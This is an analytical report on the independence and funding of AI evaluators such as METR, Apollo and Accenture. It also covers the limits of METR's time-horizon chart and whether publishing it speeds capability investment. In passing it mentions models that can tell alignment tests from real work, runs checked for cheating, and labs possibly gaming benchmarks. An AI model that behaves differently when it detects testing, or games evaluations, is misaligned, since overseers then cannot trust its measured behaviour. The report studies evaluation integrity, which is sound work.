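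Epoch explained the terms in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* and in replies on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

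A lab that has the questions and answers can raise its score without deliberately cheating. For example, its researchers might choose between two versions of a model by seeing which does better on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this or broke its promise. The worst effect of the secrecy was that mathematicians and readers who didn't know about the access had no reason to ask whether it had.

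Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the freedom to be open with its contributors. Epoch promised to give contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start. It also prepared a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. The problem set was the better remedy because it lets Epoch compare a model's results on those problems with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has, without relying on a verbal promise.

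In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. This was lower than OpenAI's earlier figure, but the model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed, so the gap doesn't show that the earlier figure was false. Epoch was still willing to publish an unflattering number about the company that had paid for the benchmark. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing lab money, but a paid evaluator may still produce useful results if it can disclose its funding terms and withhold some questions from the lab.

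### Evaluators that charge

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the newest models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, well above METR's $71 million.

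Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying because neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. A damaging report could therefore put Accenture's evaluation contract at risk and make a product it relies on look unsafe.

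Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic as a client without much trouble, so the firm as a whole depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator with one big customer would. The people at Faculty who do the evaluation could be more dependent than the firm, since the contract may pay for much of their work.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as happens in larger, established industries. It refuses payments that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest.

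These rules stop a lab from buying a particular conclusion in a single contract, but they can't stop an evaluator from hoping for another contract and understanding, without being told, that a friendly report makes one more likely. Apollo's complaint in December about its narrowed pilot at OpenAI suggests that it is willing to risk losing future work. METR charges labs nothing, but this solves only part of the problem because it has the same worry about its next period of access. If no evaluator charged labs, donors would have to pay for all of them, which would limit how many there could be.

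Ownership can create conflicts that fees do not. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that if Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. An evaluator in this position might be too hard on the lab it assesses, or might learn things that interest its shareholder.

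*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. It also calls for standard terms that stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency, and for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper treats existing safeguards as inadequate, and its contributors include staff of both METR and Apollo, which have opposite policies on payment.

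### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court had required certain industrial plants to have private environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, whose report went to the state pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system with 473 plants, about half of which kept the old arrangement.

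For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant couldn't pick one with a lenient reputation. Every auditor received the same fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent technical staff then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants ("back-checks"). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

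The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter when the true figure was about 59%, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across pollutants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

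Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them directly. This finding bears most on METR, because its defenders often point to the honesty of its staff, and the auditors' honesty depended heavily on who had chosen and paid them.

METR has something like one of these features, because its money comes from donors rather than the lab. Accenture has none. Anthropic chose both of them, and each lab in the OpenAI pilots also works with evaluators it selected. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated METR's work on the unredacted evidence. To illustrate the effect of a back-check with invented numbers, an evaluator who would gain 10 from slanting a report, and lose 40 if a second team exposed it, has reason to be honest once the chance of a back-check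 exceeds 25%. For findings that rest on redacted evidence, that chance is now close to zero.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their trial can't show how much central payment would have achieved alone. If random assignment and back-checks produced most of the improvement, METR's refusal of lab money protects it less than it appears to. Gujarat's auditors were also falsifying measurements for money, and nobody has shown that METR or any other AI evaluator has done anything similar, so the 80% figure can't be used to predict how much AI reports would improve under the same changes.

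The method would also be harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams could read METR's evidence on AI research acceleration and honestly disagree. A second team could more easily repeat a test of a model, where the tasks and scoring are fixed. Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of organisations can do this work.

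The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, which probably explains why they cut their emissions most. By contrast, when METR reported in November that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold, it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do next.

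## How does publishing capability figures change an evaluator's standing with the labs?

METR can publish figures for released models without a lab's permission, and the lab's customers, investors and rivals can all read those figures. A well-known figure therefore gives METR some influence that doesn't depend on access, as long as the figure is reliable.

### What METR publishes, and when

METR's policy is to publish a model's time-horizon estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, whether it tested the model to assess a risk, to answer a research question or out of curiosity. A lab therefore can't prevent METR from publishing an estimate for a released model just by refusing to cooperate. Even if the lab blocked a figure from tests done before release, METR could buy access afterwards and measure the model again.

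METR needs a lab's consent to use an unreleased model, and again to publish the result. The lab has a commercial reason to refuse publication, because the figure would show rivals how strong its next product is. Anthropic let METR publish scores for internal models in November 2026, but it could have redacted them. METR's rule never applies to a model that a lab permanently keeps for its own staff, however capable the model is.

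METR also warns readers not to assume the chart includes all of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. METR attributes the gaps to its limited capacity. In theory, the thousand or so runs for one model take about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so it usually takes at least one to two weeks.

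A lab that wants METR to publish a figure on launch day has to share the model early. METR added o3 to its chart on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released it, having tested it beforehand. It added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026, about eleven weeks after Google released it. The prospect of a launch-day figure gives a lab that expects a good result a small reason to cooperate, but one that expects a poor result may prefer to make METR wait until after the release, since a low figure attracts less attention months later.

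METR keeps some of its tasks private because a model that had seen the solutions in training could score well without having the ability. It will test open-weight models on those tasks only through a hosting company that retains no data. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can check its statistics. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time, and had to ask METR for more data.

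Readers use the chart to rank companies, although it arranges models by release date. The forum user tdko noted that METR had put the horizon of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at only 39 minutes, "far worse" than o3 at 90 and Claude Opus 4 at 80. METR's error bars have historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, so Gemini's horizon could have been as high as 78 minutes and o3's as low as 45. The figures therefore suggest a ranking but don't establish it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than these ranges imply, because some of the errors affect all models alike.

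### How labs have used the figures

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called METR's chart the most famous in AI. Its fame probably helps METR raise money from donors, though nobody can say how much of the $71 million it brought in. Because the chart is so well known, a lab could also quote a high figure from METR as an endorsement when it launches a model or writes a system card.

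The clearest example of a lab using METR's measure is less flattering to the lab. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the gap, according to Newsroom America. Faisal, citing Naam's analysis, puts the 80%-reliability time horizons on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Google published its data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

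Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote for METR that top engineers, such as lab employees, would be faster than the professionals METR hires. Measured by OpenAI engineers' time, the same task would be shorter than on METR's chart, and the model's horizon would be shorter too.

OpenAI was comparing two kinds of work, and its result doesn't imply that METR measured OpenAI's models wrongly. Public disputes over METR's figures are hard to find. Google arguably had the most to complain about in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored so far behind, yet it joined METR's risk assessment early the next year. This is only one case, but the poor figure evidently didn't stop Google from cooperating.

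OpenAI's post could still weaken METR's position. A lab has records of what its staff ask models to do and how often the models succeed, and METR can't get these without the lab's permission. If labs regularly publish such results, readers may care less about an outsider's benchmark, even though they can't check the labs' numbers.

### Why the original tasks ran out

METR's chart became less informative as models improved. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

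The formula for the time horizon shows why. Take b = 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, and suppose that a suite has 31 long tasks of eight hours each. A model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 65% of them, or about 20, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 77%, or about 24. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about four completed tasks. If each task is either passed or failed, chance differences in which tasks were chosen would typically move a model's score by two or three tasks. Running each task more often does little to reduce this variation when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails it.

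The confidence intervals grew accordingly. If an estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the top of its interval is four times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top was about eleven times the bottom (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes), and for Opus 4.6 it was more than twelve times. Kwa wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Labs like to announce margins of that size, but METR's chart is too imprecise to confirm or refute them.

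Analytical choices also affect the estimates more near the top of the suite. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had raised the estimates for recent models more than those for earlier ones. A lab could reasonably object to a figure that depends so much on the statistician's choices, and METR could not settle the dispute by rerunning the same tasks.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues responded with longer, more open-ended tasks that tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR is interested in these abilities because of its main worry, that AI systems could come to do most of the work of improving AI and speed up progress so much that a lab's safety tests and supervision would no longer work. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained this worry in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025.

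The exponential trend continued on the verifiable tasks, but results on tasks requiring judgement were more mixed. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff would not use the evaluations that models designed, but they rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", a substantial improvement on a year earlier, when models were "clearly below the bar".

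Such ratings are hard to turn into a trend like the one for time horizons, because there are only a few judgement tasks and moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't correspond to any number of doublings. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

These tasks also take longer to mark. A program can check thousands of coding runs, but someone at METR has to read each proposed evaluation. If a suite had 20 such tasks, with six attempts at each and an hour to mark each answer, grading one model would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

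The longer verifiable tasks have a different weakness, which is that their human times are mostly estimates. An error that grows with task length would change the apparent rate of progress. For example, if the best horizon seems to rise from one hour to 40 hours in about 19 months, it seems to have doubled 5.3 times, or once every 3.6 months. But if the 40-hour tasks would really take people 20 hours, and the one-hour estimates are correct, it doubled only 4.3 times, or once every 4.4 months. Progress would still be very fast, but METR would have overstated it.

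Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots. The plots help show whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. METR's update has an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. These can show that a task doesn't fit the pattern of the others, but finding out how long a task takes people requires having people do it.

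### What it costs to time people on long tasks

METR had this problem before November. When it expanded its task suite in January, only five of the 31 long tasks had times from people who had done them (METR, 2026). Kwa has called building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive".

The 2025 paper's human attempts lasted about three hours on average. Collecting 800 attempts at 40-hour tasks would take METR 32,000 hours of expert work, or about 16 person-years. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, this would cost $3.2 million, compared with about $250,000 for the original attempts. METR could use fewer attempts, but its estimate of each task's length would be less precise.

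The cost would be even higher because METR uses only successful attempts to calculate a task's length. If half the attempts failed, it would have to pay for twice as many. Rein said that people fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as boredom or unfamiliarity with a particular tool. METR typically pays bonuses for success, but some people then abandon hard tasks early for ones they expect to complete. If someone gives up four days into a five-day task, METR has paid for most of a week's work without getting a completion time.

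In 2025, METR allowed a model around 8 million tokens per run. Rein estimated that, for the longer tasks, this cost at least ten times less than hiring an expert, but expected running models on very long tasks to become expensive too.

METR can now afford $3.2 million, so money isn't the only obstacle. To finish 32,000 hours of work in three months, it would need about 64 suitable experts working full time, nearly twice its own staff. Models would also keep improving during the work. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a suite of week-long tasks that took a year to prepare could be out of date by the time METR first used it.

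Month-long tasks would also be hard to define. Most projects of that length involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained and done alone. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works completely independently. It's impossible to tell from METR's tasks, so different reasonable choices of tasks could produce quite different trends.

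### Does METR now depend more on labs' consent?

Evidence from inside a lab can partly replace a benchmark that has become too easy. Evaluators can see from a lab's records whether its research is speeding up, instead of inferring it from tasks that resemble research. The internal evidence seems to have changed METR's mind about Anthropic, since Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Running out of tasks was only part of why METR turned to the labs. In November 2025, six months before the 16-hour warning, it already planned to use information requested from companies in its risk assessments, alongside capability tests, extrapolation and evidence of real-world effects.

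METR also has other ways to study the question from outside, and *Notes*, its page for less polished research, lists several from 2026. One study analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another looked at whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity had become more frequent. In July, Kwa used Anthropic's published statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI to argue that coding agents alone made the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa's estimate came four months before METR published its assessment from inside the company, but it concerned individual researchers and is weaker evidence of how fast the company's models improve.

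| Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research | Does METR need a lab's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of released models | No | Few long tasks with measured human times, and nothing on internal models |
| Public contests and discoveries | No | May not resemble a lab's own research |
| Trials with developers outside the labs | No | Developers now run several agents at once |
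| Figures a lab chooses to publish | No, but the lab selects them | Outsiders can't check them |
| Internal models, records and interviews | Yes | The lab can withhold or redact them |

Some of the outside methods are weakening too. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which makes it difficult to say how long any one task took. Another METR study, of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake. That makes records of a model's real work more valuable, and the labs hold the most revealing ones.

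So METR depends more on a lab's consent when it measures the strength of internal models and the speed of the lab's research, but the November update shows that it can still publish important findings about released models.

The change still weakens METR's bargaining position. If a lab refuses access, METR can publish what it learns from outside, but the lab has less to fear from this when the capability figure for its best model could be wrong by a factor of three or more. METR also loses more when a lab refuses, because it would have learned more from the evidence inside.

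Labs could reduce this dependence by publishing their internal data, which evaluators who have no agreement with a lab could then study too. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing its data and says Google appears to be following, but calls Anthropic irresponsible for making METR redact its most compelling evidence. OpenAI and Google would still decide what to measure and release, and could stop publishing whenever the results became unwelcome.

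## Do published capability measures speed up capability work?

METR can't control who uses its time horizon estimates once it publishes them. Wall Street investors and safety researchers both study the chart of these estimates. Some people who share METR's worries about AI think the chart helps labs raise money and gives them a score to compete on. If they are right, publishing it speeds up the capability work whose dangers METR wants to reveal.

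### The funding argument

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay published on 24 June 2026 under the name fi-le, makes this case at length. Fi-le once made a task for METR's suite and is now "less proud" of having done evaluation work. The argument, parts of which fi-le leaves implicit, is that a credible chart persuades investors that AI will keep improving at a steady rate, and their money buys computing power and staff. Labs then reach any given level of capability sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to make models at that level safe.

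Fi-le compares this to a tragedy of the commons. AI companies, their investors and their suppliers profit from automating work, while everyone else bears much of the risk. Fi-le thinks the chart mostly helps the companies and investors, because ordinary people already learn what AI can do by using it. But fi-le admits that most people's impressions are about six months out of date. That is a large gap, since the best time horizon more than triples in six months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

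The argument holds even if investors misread the chart. METR (2026) warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more work. An investor who missed this would expect too much from the next doubling and might invest more than one who understood it.

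Criticism of METR's methods doesn't break the chain either, unless investors hear and believe it. Nathan Witkin complained in *Transformer* that flawed research could win over even experts if it had "a sheen of rigor". Three months later, the chart was the subject of a *New York Times* article and a Bloomberg podcast.

### Investors and lab staff who cite the chart

Fi-le's best evidence is *2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. It calls the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and credits METR with tracking it. Grady and Huang extended the curve to predict that by 2028 agents would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century.

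Sequoia based its forecast on the seven-month doubling time from METR's first paper. Like anyone else who bet on that rate, it expected slower progress than the labs delivered. By November 2026, the best models could handle tasks that take a person a working week. The length of task that models complete 50% of the time is usually about five times the length they complete 80% of the time. If the working week is a 50% figure, the 80% figure is therefore about one working day, which is roughly two years ahead of Sequoia's schedule.

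Other investors use the chart too. Alessio, a co-host of the podcast Latent Space, told METR's Joel Becker in a February 2026 interview that it was probably the most quoted chart in the investment decks he saw. In April, a host of Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots said that "a lot of investment decisions" were based on METR's charts (*Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fi-le also points to an article in *The Atlantic* that used time horizons as evidence against an AI bubble. That argument could matter more than a venture capitalist's enthusiasm, because fear of a bubble is a reason to withhold money from the whole industry.

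The boldest claim came from an OpenAI employee posting as roon, who, according to fi-le, called the graph "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend". The post reads more like a joke than a finding, but Kevin Roose repeated the idea in the *New York Times* article, reprinted as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and thought it might be only a slight exaggeration. Roose also wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory", but he named no investment that depended on the chart.

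Lab executives have also used METR's measure. Forum users who follow the chart have pointed to Sam Altman's remark that time horizons would reach days in 2026. Anthropic has also informed investors with a safety measure, though its own rather than METR's, by warning them that it might soon meet its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Would they have invested anyway?

An investor may quote a chart because it changed their mind or because it supports what they already thought. Sequoia's article gives METR one paragraph. Grady and Huang say the decisive change came in the preceding weeks, when Claude Code and other coding agents crossed a threshold, and they list products already doing work in medicine, law, recruiting and other fields. They also thank ten people for reading drafts, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann of Anthropic. Investors with that kind of access have better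 sources than a public chart. They would probably have written much the same article without METR, except for the dates.

The article also urges founders to build products on top of agents. Money invested in such companies reaches the labs mainly when the companies pay to use models. It may eventually help fund a training run, but that effect is much less direct than if investors read METR's chart and bought chips.

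Fi-le infers from the article that METR's chart probably caused more venture funding, "given that venture capitalists are herd animals". But investors who follow a herd could just as easily be following one another, or Anthropic's sales figures. The appearance of influence can be misleading, as it was with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025. When asked about the chart, a member of the forecasting team behind the scenario replied that they had formed their views on timing, and mostly finished writing, before METR published it.

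People can still learn something early from the chart. The Latent Space co-host swyx credited METR with being the first to show how much better Claude Opus 4.5 was than earlier models, and said other people discovered this over the following holidays by using it. On this account, METR's readers knew a few weeks early, which is a real advantage for an investor. But people who didn't read METR found out anyway, so the chart only let its readers learn in December what they would otherwise have learned in January.

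Share prices could help test whether published capability measures influence investors. Google's shares trade publicly, and METR published its figure for Gemini 3 Pro well after the model came out. If prices regularly moved when METR published, and not only when the models came out, that would be much better evidence of influence than quotations in investment decks. The test would work less well for private investments, because outsiders can't see the price changes.

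### What else moves the money

In late 2025, around the time of roon's post, investors were becoming more demanding. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of October that Wall Street would support only companies that could show a notable effect on revenue. In December, *What Wall Street needs to regain its AI confidence* (Axios, 2025) quoted an investment manager who said investors needed to see "actual revenue". The rise in METR's chart throughout the year had evidently not satisfied them.

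Anthropic's revenue growth gave investors a strong reason to invest, even without any estimate of what its models could do on METR's tasks. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the company's disclosed annualised revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and $47 billion at its next funding round. The first of those increases more than tripled revenue in about four months. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes the growth to business demand for Claude's coding abilities and, more recently, to the Mythos model's success at finding security flaws. Even the hosts of Odd Lots, who had invited METR to discuss its chart, opened their April episode by marvelling at a chart of Anthropic's revenue.

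Revenue and time horizons would rise together even if no investor had heard of METR, because customers pay for models that can do longer tasks. A correlation between METR's time-horizon chart and investment therefore can't show whether the chart increases investment.

Some of the largest sums come from companies that know the labs well and want to sell to them. Fortune (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report in January that OpenAI would take $40 billion from Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. All three companies can learn directly from OpenAI how good its models are.

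High time horizons also haven't kept investors from worrying about companies' heavy spending. Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem* (August 2026) reported that Meta's shares were nearly $200 below their peak as it kept investing, and that Elon Musk's account of what SpaceX would need to spend had unnerved investors. Meta is not a leader on METR's chart, which weakens the example. But Axios also reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had rattled investors, and Google's models are on the chart.

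The timing of AI progress is further evidence against a large effect. The trend that Kwa and colleagues found began in 2019, six years before they published it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that progress on Epoch AI's index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about a year before METR's paper. The chart can't have started that acceleration, though it might have helped to sustain it.

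### How large could the effect be?

Suppose the chart did persuade investors to pay for more computing power than they otherwise would have. The next question is how much sooner that would bring a given capability. If the computing power used for training grows by a factor g each year, a one-time increase of a fraction x brings a given amount forward by

ln(1 + x)/ln(g) years

With fourfold annual growth, a 1% increase saves the labs ln(1.01)/ln(4) = 0.0072 years, or 2.6 days.

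*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found historical growth of three to four times a year. The table includes a slower rate, in case spending growth slows, and a faster one for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. The post estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. All the results are illustrative and assume that nothing else about the labs' work changes.

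| Growth per year | Time saved by 1% more compute | Time saved by 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.2 days | 50 days |
| Threefold | 3.3 days | 32 days |
| Fourfold | 2.6 days | 25 days |
| Tenfold (effective compute) | 1.6 days | 15 days |

A given boost saves less time when the labs are already moving fast, so the chart's effect on investors would matter more in a slowdown. Goldman Sachs expected spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $398 billion in 2025 to $539 billion in 2026, and then by only 17% in 2027, according to estimates that Fortune reported in January 2026.

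If training compute rises in proportion to total spending, 10% more compute would cost about $54 billion in 2026. To bring capabilities forward by about a month, the chart would have to be responsible for all of that extra spending, every year. Nobody has shown that it is responsible for even $5.4 billion of it.

The few weeks' lead that swyx described allows a rough guess at a realistic figure. Suppose, generously, that because of METR every investor came to believe what the chart shows, and did so two weeks sooner. Goldman's figures imply that spending will grow by about 35% in 2026. At that rate, spending that runs two weeks ahead of schedule is about 1.2% higher at any moment, which saves about three or four days at historical rates of compute growth. The saving would be smaller still because, according to Odd Lots, data-centre investments were already largely fixed through 2027 or 2028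 when it interviewed METR. A new point on the chart could therefore do little to change how much computing power labs have before then.

The total time saved is larger if the chart permanently raises the growth rate. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year instead of fourfold, a level otherwise three years away would arrive about 19 days sooner, and one five years away about 32 days sooner. Spending on staff might have this effect, because a researcher hired this year can still be finding better methods next year. In general, a lasting 1% increase in the pace of progress saves about 1% of the remaining time, or 11 days out of three years.

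A small head start would usually stay small even if AI research accelerates. Suppose a lab's pace depends only on how capable its AI already is. If the lab reaches today's level three days early, it will follow the same path from an earlier start and reach every later level three days early, however steeply progress accelerates. The lab will do more in those three days once research is faster, but safety researchers still lose only three days.

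The exception would be if extra money decided whether the acceleration could sustain itself. On METR's notes page, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new paper that models how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to make it self-sustaining. If a lab were just short of that threshold and a little more computing power would take it past, the money could save years, and the table would be no guide to its effect. This version of the funding argument should worry METR most, but it depends on the industry being very close to the threshold and unable to cross it with the hundreds of billions of dollars it is already spending.

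### Is the chart another Moore's law?

A chart could also speed up progress without attracting any money, if labs treated it as a target. Fi-le compares such a chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore ran a semiconductor company, and fi-le argues that his law was more a prescription for the industry than a description of it. Carver Mead, who coined the term, said in 1992 that the law was about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe". Moore described it in 2000 as "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than the law predicted, so they all invested to keep up.

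A shared target was useful for chips because many companies had to plan together. A firm that makes equipment for chip factories has to start work years before anyone uses its machines, and it can do so with more confidence if it knows how small the components will be by then. A future time horizon is much less useful to a lab's suppliers. Someone who learns that models will have a 100-hour horizon next year can't deduce which chips to design or which training methods to try.

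Labs also can't measure their progress against METR's chart very precisely, because the figures often come late and have wide confidence intervals. A chip company, by contrast, can measure its components and know whether it has hit the target.

Still, even a rough measure can cause the fear of falling behind that Moore thought so important. A lab might see a rival's model far above its own on the chart and move staff to work on agents. It would probably have noticed the rival's success anyway, from customers or from using the model, but the chart would make the gap easier to explain to managers and investors.

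After METR announced a doubling time of seven months, the labs progressed about twice as fast. That doesn't look like an industry aiming at a published trend. Moore's account allows for faster progress, since he said companies invested to move *at least* as fast as the curve. But if labs were pacing themselves by METR's trend, more of them would probably have stayed near it.

### Training for METR's tasks

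Labs could raise their scores more directly by training on the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* (Goel, 2025), published in December, explains how. Most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours came from a collection called HCAST, whose public documentation describes each task's topic. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in METR's data were that long. Many of the candidates for those 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. A lab could generate similar problems or pay a data company to write them.

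Solving a few more tasks can visibly raise a model's time horizon. A commenter on Goel's post gave overall scores of 75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70% for GPT-5. That is a gap of eight or nine tasks on the original suite of 170, but Opus's time horizon was about twice as long (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes). If every task counts equally, each additional success raises the horizon by around 9%. Two or three would raise it by 19% to 30%, or about a month of progress at recent rates.

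This is enough to change which lab leads, but not to produce the trend. Suppose a model failed seven of the 14 tasks and the lab then trained it to pass them. By the same rough calculation, its horizon would rise by about 85%, which is less than one doubling. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the best horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 12 hours, or almost four doublings. METR has also enlarged the suite since then, so each task counts for less.

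Goel also suspected that METR's use of a logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that a different curve also gave an exponential trend, and the discussion that followed greatly weakened this objection. The choice of tasks remained the more serious problem. A lab can inflate its time horizon without meaning to, because METR measures the skills that labs are trying hardest to improve. Goel did not accuse any lab of training models to do well on METR's chart and thought labs probably had other incentives.

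Customers pay for coding agents, and labs want AI that can help with their own research. When Odd Lots asked METR's president, Chris Painter, why METR had chosen software tasks, he said the industry was very focused on them before METR started. METR chose its tasks to follow the labs' priorities, so the match between those tasks and priorities is not evidence that the labs followed METR.

Gaming would do a different kind of harm from the one fi-le fears. A lab that trains a model on a few known task types may raise its score without making it more capable. The chart then misleads readers, and the lab has spent time and money on something other than real progress. Capability work speeds up only if the training makes the model better at long tasks in general. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it. One would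 expect this gap if labs had concentrated training on tasks that a program can score, whether or not they had METR's tasks in mind.

There is also some evidence that developers target METR's chart less than other benchmarks. Goel thought that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could easily overtake the chart's leaders by training on the right problems. Four months later, METR staff told Odd Lots that Chinese models were 9 to 12 months behind on time horizons, a larger gap than their published benchmark scores suggested. The staff hinted that the developers might be gaming those other benchmarks. If so, they either had not tried to game METR's or had found it harder than Goel expected.

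### What a large effect would look like

A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered the steering argument in a forum discussion. The researcher accepted that METR could hardly draw attention to time horizons without creating some hype, but thought the benefits far outweighed it. The researcher argued that labs already believed AI could soon improve itself and were openly trying to make that happen, so METR was telling the public what the labs already thought. The researcher also said that METR had made some choices about presentation to discourage a race.

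The researcher then described what people would see if the work mainly increased investment in self-improving AI. Labs would ask METR how to make their models better agents. Businesses would choose AI suppliers by their models' time horizons. Labs would set targets in their roadmaps, leaked or public, such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. This reply evidently predates METR's 16-hour warning of May 2026, so the list can now be compared with what happened.

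| Expected sign of a large effect | What the public record showed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labs ask METR how to make models better agents | No known case. METR's published work with labs is about risk, safeguards and testing |
| Businesses choose suppliers by time horizon | No known case. Accounts of Anthropic's growth credit its coding and security abilities |
| Roadmaps set time-horizon targets | No known target, but Altman predicted horizons of days, and OpenAI and Google published data that others convert into horizons |

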